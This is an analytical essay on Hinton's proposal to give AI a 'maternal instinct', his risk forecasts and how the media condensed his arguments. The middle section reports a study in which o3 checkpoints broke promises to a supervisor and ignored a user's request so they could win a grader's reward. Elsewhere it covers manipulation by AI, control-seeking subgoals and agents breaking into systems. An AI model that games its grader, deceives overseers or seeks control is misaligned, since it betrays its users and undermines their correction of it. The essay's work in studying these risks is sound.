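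Developers can't reward a model for human wellbeing directly, so they have to use something they can measure, such as ratings from users or from another model. These ratings can be a poor guide to wellbeing. In a mild example from April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot flatter people, and said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. People often enjoy flattery, but their enjoyment is not a good measure of how they are doing, just as quietness is not a good measure of how a baby is doing, because a drugged baby is also quiet.

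### Values that developers already train

Some companies already try to give their models values. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements provide the reward for further training. In 2024 Anthropic added character training, in which Claude wrote answers that suited traits such as curiosity and then ranked them.

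The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to care about the people it talks to and about humanity, so it isn't quite true that nobody is putting much effort into making AI care about people. Unlike Hinton's proposal, the document asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight ahead of its other values, because training may have gone wrong without anyone noticing, including Claude. Hinton thinks oversight will eventually fail. Even if he is right, it makes sense to keep it while it works, since the first attempts at a caring AI will probably have faults.

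Hinton also wants developers to choose training text as carefully as parents choose what a child reads. There is some evidence that this would help. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents in which AI behaves well cut the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The models were small, and answering questions well is much easier than looking after people for decades.

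### Do models care, or do they want the marks?

Hinton said on *Firing Line* that current training produces very clever systems that are extremely fixated on getting rewards. He was referring to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and updates to the model's weights make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this makes models care about the grader itself. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of a version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed.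 Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that valued honesty would have kept its promise either way. The later version mostly did whatever it thought would score well, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request because it could see that the grader rewarded even ones.

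The team also ran 14 coding tests on style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The models generally became more likely to side with the grader during training, while their response to disagreements between other parties changed comparatively little. Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

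These results support Hinton's complaint about reinforcement learning for capability, but they don't describe the public version of o3, which also had safety training. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. "Extremely fixed" is too strong a description of models that took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 per cent of transcripts, on tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

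The study also raises a difficulty for training a maternal instinct. If a developer rewards caring answers, a model that cares about people gets full marks, but so does one that has merely worked out what a caring answer looks like. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't penalise the second model, because nothing is wrong with its answers. The two models would behave differently only when no grader was watching or when the grader had lost power over them, which is when people would most need the instinct.

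Their method could at least help detect the problem. A developer could train one copy of a caring model on documents saying that the grader rewards care, and another on documents saying that it rewards speed, then check whether the second copy still looked after people. The test isn't foolproof. Some models recognised the set-up and chose the users' preference because they thought the test would reward it.

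### Built-in obedience

LeCun responded to the Las Vegas speech on LinkedIn. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him calling Hinton's idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". In LeCun's design, the two most important guardrails on a machine's objectives are submission to humans and empathy. The design would also include many simpler guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

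LeCun had set out the design in a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*. A system of this kind predicts what each possible plan would lead to and picks the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking guardrails

Suppose the fastest way for a machine to lay a table has a task cost of 1 but a guardrail cost of 100, because the machine would swing a knife past a child. A slower way has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost, so the machine chooses that one. In his 2022 paper, LeCun made some of these costs permanent, so that learning can't change them.

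LeCun's proposal is more definite than Hinton's and avoids some of the uncertainty about what a model has learned from its rewards. But a measure of empathy is much harder to write than a rule about knives. If the measure is only approximate, a very capable planner may find a way to score well and still hurt people. Obedience and empathy can also conflict. A submissive machine might obey an order to harm someone, whereas a mother would refuse to harm her child. LeCun would have to decide which guardrail takes priority. Hinton would choose empathy because he expects submission to fail.

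Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and now runs the alignment company Softmax, told the same conference that people should build collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. Collaboration works well between parties who need each other. A superintelligence might soon stop needing people and would then keep cooperating only if it cared about them or its agreements.

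### Dignity and self-government

Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN the day after his speech that motherhood was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody "should be asked or should choose to let go of our dignity", according to Egan. Li was talking about AI as a powerful tool, whereas Hinton expects it to stop being a tool and thinks people won't be offered the choice. So they disagree mostly about whether people will lose control of AI. If people keep control, Li is right that they have no reason to accept the role of babies.

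Giving AI the role of a mother has drawbacks. In 1840 Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild, watchful government that provided for all its citizens' needs. He wrote that it would be like a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them in childhood forever. Human parents expect their children to grow up and take over, but people would never catch up with a superintelligence that kept improving.

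A kind machine might let people hold elections, pass laws and make most of their own mistakes, and intervene only to prevent a catastrophe. But they would have this freedom only as long as the machine allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. People under a benevolent superintelligence would be in the same position.

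Hinton answers, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Most people would choose an AI that parents them if those were the only options. Hinton leaves out a third option, the halt to AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because he doesn't expect it to happen.

### Mothers and fathers

In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026), the journalist Marie Boran objects to a dated view of motherhood and asks for governance and accountability instead. She notes that maternal instinct is a contested idea that poorly fits the varied realities of pregnancy, birth and caregiving. Part of the stereotype came from the press, since the phrase "traditional femininity" is from Rogelberg's *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025) and isn't a quotation from Hinton.

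Boran is right about the label "maternal", and Hinton could use "parental" instead without losing anything. Fathers and adoptive parents look after babies too, and Rosenblatt's male rats cared for pups. Governance is also compatible with the proposal, since a law could require companies to do the research Hinton wants. But if he is right about control, governance can't replace that research, because laws restrain companies and a superintelligence might not obey them.

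### Simulated care

Within days of the Sana summit, Marcus objected to the word "beings". He wrote that language models are "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings", and that Hinton should know better. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. But a program could seek control of computers without having feelings, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had feelings. A program that reliably protected people would likewise be useful even if it felt nothing for them.

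The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Boran cites, makes the related criticism that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have, so machines can at best simulate caring. Boran adds that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how a machine will behave when its incentives change. The chemistry matters less than Thagard suggests if some other mechanism can do the same job. Boran's point is much harder to answer, because the later version of o3 changed its behavior in this way when it concluded that the grader would reward something else.

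### Whether the instinct would last

A system that could rewrite its own code might delete its maternal instinct. Hinton replied in Las Vegas that most superintelligent mothers wouldn't want to, "because they don't want us to die". He gave Zhao (2025) much the same answer that December, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. The logic is sound, because a mother who loves her child won't take a pill that makes her indifferent to it if she can foresee what would happen to the child.

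The proposal works only if the system values people's welfare for its own sake. People don't value many of their own drives that way. The Transmitter argues that hunger controls animals very durably, but people have invented drugs that weaken it, and millions take them because they would rather be thin. People have also invented contraception. A system that experienced its concern for people as a nuisance might also look for a way to reduce it. It could do this gradually, like a tired mother who would never give up her baby but would take something to sleep through the crying for one night.

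Hinton's "most" is also a weak assurance. If each of 100 superintelligences independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the instinct, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 37 per cent. If any lost it, the rest would have to protect people from them. Copies of one model would be more likely to keep or lose the instinct together.

A caring system might also fail to pass on the instinct when it builds a more capable successor. It would face the same problem Hinton does now, which is how to make something smarter than its creator care about people.

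## How Hinton's forecasts have fared

Hinton has forecast when superintelligence will arrive and how likely it is to end badly. The urgency of making AI care about people depends on both. He got one forecast badly wrong, but others look right or even too cautious, and the biggest are not yet due. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "All of his predictions have been wrong," as Constantin reports.

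### Radiologists

Huang's best example comes from a conference in Toronto in October 2016. Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He hedged the date, adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." He reasoned that a network would get far more experience, which is also why he now expects digital minds to know more than people. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff "but hasn't yet looked down".

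Ten years later the United States doesn't have plenty. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 per cent and that there was still "a huge shortage". In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and about a fifth of the advertisements were more than 60 days old. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. (The shortage of 600 people in O'Donnell and Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, is a different one. It concerns the technologists who operate the scanners in the San Francisco Bay Area.)

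An ageing population explains part of the demand for radiologists, but AI also hasn't taken over the work it can do. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and nobody knows who would be responsible if a program missed a tumour. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. In *Fool's Expertise* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argues that Hinton would have learned this if he had asked what radiologists do. Cantrill thinks Hinton's warnings about humanity go beyond his expertise in the same way.

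The part of the forecast within his expertise has done much better. "Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening" (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show how well a program would do alone, and breast screening is only a small part of radiology. But according to Ifeng, Huang himself says that AI now analyses images better than people do, which is roughly what Hinton predicted.

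Better detection doesn't necessarily save doctors time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says detection tools can in some ways slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which detections are real. Suppose five scans in 1,000 show a tumour, and a program flags all five along with 5 per cent of the healthy scans. Someone then has to check about 55 scans, of which about 50 are healthy. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) says people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Hospitals therefore need trained radiologists even if Hinton was right about how well AI can read scans.

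Hinton soon softened the forecast. In 2017 he told the *New Yorker* that radiologists would move on from perceptual work that a "highly trained pigeon" could probably do. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis. That narrower reading makes his forecast defensible, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed it, almost no new ones would have qualified since about 2021.

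Hinton wrongly assumed that people would quickly give machines any work the machines did better. His takeover warning relies partly on a similar assumption, since a system gains control more easily if people hand control to it. Radiology is some reason to expect people to do this more slowly than Hinton thinks. But in programming, no insurer requires a licensed person to write the code, and AI now writes most of it at the leading companies, which is a reason to expect the opposite.

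### Reasoning and superintelligence

On *60 Minutes* in October 2023, Hinton said that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". Marcus replied in his annotations that machines had replaced no radiologists in the seven years since 2016. Hinton's five years end in October 2028, and even then the forecast would be hard to refute because he said only "may well".

AI is already better than nearly everyone at mathematical reasoning, and it has improved very quickly at unfamiliar problems. The ARC-AGI test consists of small visual puzzles, each with a rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5 per cent using an enormous amount of computing. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent earlier that year.

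People still have some advantages over AI. They keep learning on the job, which ordinary chatbots barely do, and they seem to learn more from each word. Their advantage is bigger in physical work. In October 2026, according to Huxiu, Hinton said plumbing would probably remain a good job for another ten years or so, because machines are bad at manual work in awkward places. His 2023 forecast was about reasoning, though, and it looks likely to come true early for problems that can be solved entirely on a computer.

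His forecast for superintelligence has a wider range. In March 2023 he told CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people. The range runs from May 2028 to May 2043, so it is too early to say that he missed it.

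Since then he has moved towards the early end. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by April 2025 AI had developed even faster than Hinton expected. At the Sana summit in spring 2026, according to the small news site puresource-news, he expected AI to pass the world's best mathematicians within a decade and perhaps match Einstein within 20 years. Unlike his radiology forecast, in which he expected change too soon, the mathematics forecast already looked too slow by November, when he told Hoover, in Ifeng's translation, that superintelligence might come within the next few years.

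Some of his 2026 statements give even less time. He told the *Guardian* in October that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the arrival of alien beings, as he calls AI systems. On Raza's podcast that month he spoke of one or two years. Huxiu explains that he meant the time left to prepare regulation and safety tests, not a date for extinction. "What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?", a paper he had put his name to in September with Yoshua Bengio and others, calls the evidence preliminary and says that limits on computing, data or training time could slow the process.

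Other researchers have also brought their dates forward, though they disagree widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The same month, the researcher Ege Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that full automation was still decades away.

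Hinton's "few years" is at the early end of these forecasts. But the forecasts all predate the mathematical results of 2026, which are a reason to bring the later dates forward.

### Where the 10 to 20 per cent comes from

Hinton's best-known number is the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Ifeng traces it back to 2023, when he gave about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic consequences. In December 2024, on the BBC's *Today* programme, he said 10 to 20 per cent. Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister, pointed out that the number was going up, and Hinton more or less agreed. The outcome and the period have varied since then, and dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) has one of the highest versions:

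| When | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Catastrophic consequences | Not stated | About 10% |
| December 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| July 2025 | Catastrophic harm | 20 years | 20% |
| Spring 2026 | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Above 10% |
| October 2026 | Extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |

Some of these forecasts imply different levels of risk. If the risk were equal every year, a 15 per cent chance over 30 years would mean only about 5 per cent over ten, and a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean 27 per cent over 30, well above his usual range. The numbers are compatible if most of the danger comes soon after superintelligence arrives and he expects that to happen within the decade. In that case, his position has changed more than the steady "10 to 20 per cent" suggests.

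On *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025, Hinton called his public estimate of the risk "just gut" and said he was hopeful because people still make these systems and are pretty ingenious. In 2024 he had said that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and that he gave a lower one in public because other experts thought the risk was smaller. His public figure therefore partly reflects those experts' opinions, so it can't count as independent support for them.

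Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 per cent, rising to 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause was a failure to control AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did win gold by then. This is a reason to doubt their forecasts of AI's abilities, though not necessarily their forecasts of its dangers.

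In October 2026, according to Ifeng, a *Lancet* commission of 35 experts ranked malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict as the top threats to human health this century, but said the likelihood remained low. Malicious use is also a different danger from a machine taking control by itself.

Careful people can disagree this much because the risk of extinction depends on several uncertain probabilities multiplied together. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives in the next few decades, a 50 per cent chance that some system then tries to take over, and a 40 per cent chance that it succeeds and people die out. The overall risk is then 16 per cent, near the middle of Hinton's range. With 90, 70 and 60 per cent it is 38 per cent, and with 50, 20 and 20 per cent it is 2 per cent. Nobody has data that would rule out any of these sets of numbers.

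### Huang and the bus

Huang told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" or on research. In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) quotes him as adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang also thinks such predictions do harm because they may scare young people away from college.

He is right about the science, and Hinton mostly agrees. Scribner notes that Hinton had called estimates like his a "wild guess" on CNN in August. But in September, according to Ifeng, Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was silly and rash to put the risk at 1 per cent. If 10 per cent is a wild guess, Hinton has no good grounds for being so sure that 1 per cent is wrong.

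Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang told CBS there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030. That forecast is no better than Hinton's and much bolder, since no experiment could show that the risk is exactly zero. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang also questions the motives of AI leaders who warn of doom. Hinton replied that people's gut feelings about the risk tend to match their financial interests. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, which is a reason to trust Huang's forecast less, but this doesn't support Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent.

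Hinton was right about the forecast he held longest, that neural networks would work, so it is also unfair to call his record all wrong. Nvidia owes most of its business to the success of neural networks. But being right about what networks can do is little evidence that he is right about whether they will kill everyone. His estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction is hard to test, because he also considers survival more likely, and nobody would be left to check the forecast after an extinction.

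Hinton answered Huang in the *Guardian* on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Constantin quotes him as saying that if you heard there was a 10 per cent chance of a bus crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks 10 per cent is too small to worry about, and it would work for a far smaller number. A commuter who took 500 bus trips a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash, would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one crash that year. Hinton therefore doesn't need his figure to be accurate, as long as he is right that the risk isn't negligible. But the reply gives no evidence that he is. People can estimate roughly how often buses crash from millions of journeys, but nobody has built a superintelligence.

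The comparison also supports a stronger policy than the one Hinton wants. Someone who believes a bus has a 10 per cent chance of crashing stays off it, and the equivalent for AI would be the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares demand. Hinton thinks AI is too useful for people to stop building it, so he asks for it to be made safer as development continues.

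## What the arguments lost in short broadcasts

Most people who know Hinton's warnings know them from versions about as short as his remark about the bus. He gave the long version at EmTech on May 3, 2023, and several short ones that month within a week of it, so anyone can compare them. His views can hardly have changed in that time, so the differences must come from editors, interviewers or Hinton himself.

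One short version of the arguments is the interview in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. Two more aired on American public television. PBS NewsHour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023) runs 8 minutes 26 seconds, and the conversation on *Amanpour and Company* runs just under 18 minutes. The *60 Minutes* segment followed in October, and CBS's *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023) lasts 13 minutes. The nearest equivalent for 2026 is the *Firing Line* interview. Ifeng describes its Chinese text as a translation of the interview's main content, so the broadcast may include points missing from that text.

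Headline writers then shortened the broadcast versions further, as in Taylor's (2023) Fortune article on the BBC interview, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*.

| Claim | Long form | Broadcast form | Headline form | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Copies with the same weights learn from different data and combine the changes | BBC: like 10,000 people who all know what any one of them learns. Amanpour and Company: copies swap trillions of bits a second. NewsHour and *60 Minutes*: absent | Absent | How copies combine what they learn, and that they do it in training |
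| Immortality | A model outlives its hardware if someone has stored the weights and can run them elsewhere | Absent from all four 2023 interviews | Absent | The whole claim |
| Better learning algorithm | Backpropagation may pack more knowledge into fewer connections than the brain does | NewsHour, Amanpour and *60 Minutes*: a trillion connections against 100 trillion. BBC: only that GPT-4 knows more than a person | Absent | Any account of backpropagation |
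| Control as a subgoal | More control helps with almost any goal | NewsHour: in full. BBC: with Vladimir Putin as the culprit. Amanpour and *60 Minutes*: absent | Taylor: AI starts to set itself objectives "like gaining power" | Why a machine would want control |
| Persuasion | A much smarter machine could manipulate people as a parent manipulates a two-year-old | NewsHour: the two-year-old and Machiavelli. *60 Minutes*: Machiavelli. *Firing Line*: the person at the kill switch | Fortune's opening sentence, October 2023: AI "could learn to manipulate" people | Often, any reason for a machine to use the ability |

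Lack of time explains less of these omissions than one might expect. The Amanpour interview is more than twice as long as the NewsHour one, yet it omits the arguments about subgoals and about a machine persuading people to let it past them. Hinton speaks about 1,100 words in the NewsHour transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, but about 850 in the longer *60 Minutes* segment. About 100 of those are about his father, an expert on beetles. CBS also gave time to robots that play football, a story by Google's chatbot and the paint riddle.

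### What the editors changed

The BBC quotes Hinton as saying that "right now" GPT-4 knows far more than a person, but the sentence introducing the quotation says only that chatbots "could soon overtake" the information in a human brain. The article also explains that neural networks resemble the brain "in the way they learn and process information", but a few paragraphs later Hinton says he has concluded that digital intelligence is very different from ours. A reader who trusted the explanation would have trouble seeing what he was worried about.

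In the interview, Hinton said that digital systems have many copies of the same weights, and that these copies can learn separately but share what they know. He then compared them to 10,000 people. *Geoffrey Hinton*, in The Week, kept the comparison but left out the explanation before it. Its quotations go from "very different from the intelligence we have" straight to "So it's as if you had 10,000 people", so the comparison no longer follows from anything and the shared knowledge sounds like telepathy.

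A much smaller cut affected Hinton's claim about immortality. In Brown's article about EmTech for MIT Sloan, Hinton says, "If … you can find another piece of hardware", the model can live again. The ellipsis replaces his other condition, that somebody has stored the weights. Without that condition, a claim about backing up a file sounds more like a claim that the machine survives by itself.

The subgoal argument changed more. When the BBC asked Hinton about "bad actors", he described "just a kind of worst-case scenario", in which someone like Putin gives robots the ability to create their own subgoals. Taylor's headline keeps the worst case but leaves out Putin, so the AI begins to set its own objectives without anyone giving it that ability. This isn't what Hinton told the BBC, though it happens to be closer to what he believes, since at EmTech he expected that somebody would build in this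 ability sooner or later and noted that ChatGPT already had some of it.

A headline can include the reasoning if it is long enough. Ma's September 2026 headline for Fortune included the words "Even without a bad actor, AI 'may derive subgoals'", and added that these subgoals could make AI want to get rid of people. This covers most of the argument and answers the question that the Putin example raised.

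*60 Minutes* lost the distinction between backpropagation and a less efficient way of learning, a loss that is harder to notice. Pelley's narration explains learning with one of the football robots. When it scores, the message "that pathway was right" goes back through all the layers, and the correct connections get stronger. This is closer to the single broadcast signal that neuroscientists consider inefficient than to backpropagation, which works out a separate correction for every weight. So when Hinton then says on the programme that machines may have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections, viewers have just heard a worse way described.

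CBS did keep Hinton's doubts. He says that a takeover is "a possibility", that he isn't saying it will happen, and that he can't see a path that guarantees safety. His last words in the segment are "we just don't know". CBS News gave the video a more comforting title, in which AI might take over "if it isn't developed responsibly". This implies that responsible development would be enough to prevent a takeover, which nobody says in CBS News' transcript.

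Print reports of the same broadcast erred in the opposite direction. Hinton said that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". Fortune reported that he believes AI "will soon become smarter than humans". This wording removes the doubt, replaces reasoning with intelligence in general and changes five years to "soon".

A subheading does something similar in Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, a Channel 4 News article. Hinton told Kennedy that if a superintelligence saw people as an obstacle, it "could easily get rid of us", but the subheading, "Could easily get rid of us", omits the condition. Kennedy also writes that superintelligence could follow quickly once AI "is capable of replicating itself", though she has just described AI that develops a better version of itself. These are different, because any program that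 can copy a file can replicate a model, and the copy will be exactly as capable as the original.

### "Slight regrets"

The best-known report about Hinton's feelings, from an interview in The New York Times, is that he regrets his life's work. He objected two days later at EmTech, saying that the reporter had tried hard to get him to admit to regrets, that he had finally conceded "slight regrets", and that the paper had reported these as regrets.

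The Times reported Hinton's slight regrets fairly. It wrote that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work, and it printed his consolation that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Other outlets dropped the qualification when they summarised the article. The BBC reported him as saying "he now regretted his work". Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, put the regret in the headline and gave the threat from bad actors as its cause. Hinton did mention bad actors in the Times, but he was describing the danger, not explaining his regret.

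By October, Pelley was telling viewers that Hinton had "no regrets because of AI's potential for good". Within about five months, audiences had heard that Hinton had slight regrets, that he regretted his life's work and that he had no regrets. At EmTech he had also said that his research was a reasonable thing to do at the time. A person can believe that and still feel uneasy about the result, but none of the shorter versions included both views.

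Hinton had more success with another correction that week. Some reports implied that he had left Google to criticise it. He denied this on Twitter the same day, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included the denial. The BBC quoted his praise for the company, and he told Amanpour and Company that the story people wanted to tell was "more or less the opposite of the truth". The quick public denial probably helped because reporters could quote it while they were still writing, whereas a remark on a conference stage reached far fewer of them.

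### Questions that nobody asked

Marcus blames the interviewer, Pelley, for much of what was wrong with the *60 Minutes* interview. He complains of "way too many softballs" and "essentially zero effort to press him" on the facts. When Hinton says that machines will become conscious in time, Marcus wants to know how much time, which kind of machines and what he means by "conscious". When Hinton says that AI is already comparable with radiologists, Marcus thinks Pelley should have brought up the 2016 forecast, which was seven years old by then and easy to find.

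Marcus had been arguing with Hinton for thirty years, and he wanted Pelley, in part, to make his case for him. Pelley asked several good questions, including why people couldn't just turn the systems off, how engineers could fail to understand something they had designed, and why machines would want to take over. But the broadcast lacks follow-up questions. After Hinton says that the systems will have learned from Machiavelli and will "know how to do it", Pelley's narration uses the words "know how" to move on to Hinton's ancestors, who included the mathematician George Boole and the surveyor after whom Mount Everest is named.

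Geoff Bennett of the NewsHour got much more from Hinton with one follow-up. After Hinton told him that machines could easily manipulate people, Bennett asked why they would want to and whether that would require sentience. Hinton set sentience aside and gave the argument from subgoals, starting with the example of someone who needs a taxi to get to the airport. He said a machine with the subgoal of getting more control might manipulate people into giving it more power without their having "a clue what's going on".

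This is the fullest account of that step in any of the short interviews, and it takes about a minute and a half. Pelley's question, "Why would they want to?", was nearly the same as Bennett's. In the broadcast, Hinton answers only that it isn't clear people can stop them from ever wanting to. The edited programme doesn't show whether Hinton left out the reason or CBS cut it.

Marcus is right that Pelley's interview was too soft, but the softness also kept Hinton from giving his best answer. Viewers who hear a conclusion without the reasons must judge it mostly by the speaker's reputation, and CBS opens by telling them that they have Hinton "to thank" for AI. Marcus objects to that too, pointing out that the field dates from a conference in 1956, when Hinton was eight.

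Bennett also raised the complaint that talk of a takeover distracts from fraud, misinformation and discrimination. Hinton replied that he wanted to add to those worries, not replace them. His answer was short, but viewers at least learned that other experts disagreed with his priorities.

### What Hinton shortened himself

Hinton was responsible for some of the loss himself. On Amanpour and Company, he said that the brain's learning algorithm wasn't as good as the machines' and that "in particular" this was because brains can't exchange information fast. Six days earlier, at EmTech, he had presented information sharing as a separate part of the argument. The merged version is shorter, but it ties his strongest point, about sharing, to his weakest, about the algorithm. A viewer who later heard that the brain had the better algorithm after all would think that the point about sharing had been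 refuted too.

He also told Sreenivasan that copies share what they have learned "just by copying the weight". Taken literally, this wouldn't work. If one copy has learned some medicine and another some law, and the first replaces its weights with the second's, it gains the law but loses the medicine. The copies have to average their changes, which he could have said just as briefly.

On the BBC, Hinton said that copies of a model share their knowledge "instantly", and compared them to 10,000 people who all know whatever one of them learns. This sounds like a description of chatbots in use, although copies pool what they learn mainly during training. Lack of time can't explain why he left out "during training", which is only two words. He probably took it for granted, as an engineer would.

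At EmTech, Hinton used the example of a doctor with 100 million patients to show what a system gains from more data. On the NewsHour, he presented a similar doctor, who has seen "a few hundred million patients", as one of the good things AI will bring to medicine. Both uses are reasonable, but the NewsHour audience never heard about pooling, which is how a digital doctor could see so many patients.

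The most surprising omission was on *Firing Line*, where Hinton didn't explain why a machine would come to want to be rid of people. Hoover had asked him to go through every step from a superintelligence to the destruction of humanity. In Ifeng's translation, he answered that there were countless ways to do it, mentioned an engineered virus that harms people but not machines, and said he saw no need to speculate about the details. He said that if the machines were much smarter and wanted to be rid of people, people would be finished. That same autumn, he was explaining to other journalists how subgoals could lead a machine to want this.

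Hinton's account of why superintelligence is close had also changed. On *Firing Line* he said it was because AI now does much of the research that improves AI. He didn't mention copies, immortality or the number of connections in that answer. This is probably a change of emphasis rather than a loss. In 2023 he had to persuade people that machines could overtake them at all, and by November 2026 fewer people needed persuading.

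### Whether podcasts put the reasoning back

Podcasts restored much of what short broadcasts left out. In October 2025, Jon Stewart let Hinton explain how to build a bird detector from the pixels up, which takes up a large part of the conversation in The Singju Post's transcript. *60 Minutes* had covered the same material in a few sentences about a robot. Hinton compares the strength of a connection to the number of votes one neuron gives another for going "ping". He explains that Donald Hebb's rule for strengthening connections fails by itself because all the connections get strong and the network has something like a seizure. He then goes through the edge detector from his EmTech talk, weight by weight. Stewart interrupts constantly, gets ahead of himself and has to be slowed down, and Hinton calls him the smart student in the front row who knows nothing but asks good questions.

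Hinton also returned to pooling in two podcast interviews. On *The Diary of a CEO*, he compared trillions of bits a second with ordinary speech for Steven Bartlett, and on the Big Technology Podcast he described the averaging that the BBC and PBS versions lack. In his hour-long lecture at Queen's University in January 2026, he still argued, according to Stellar Moments, that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation.

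A longer broadcast doesn't always include more of the argument. Raza's podcast in October 2026 lasted 55 minutes, but the main points in Huxiu's account are regulation, the time left to prepare, jobs, education and Hinton's own research. Its newest idea is that companies should have to prove an advanced model safe before releasing it, as drug companies must for a new medicine. A listener would learn from this what to do about the danger, but very little about why it exists.

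Hinton also simplified when he wasn't rushed. When Stewart suggested that learning makes new connections in the brain, Hinton told him, "It won't make new connections." He then said that the main way the brain learns is by changing the strength of connections, which is his real point. But brains do form new synapses when they learn.

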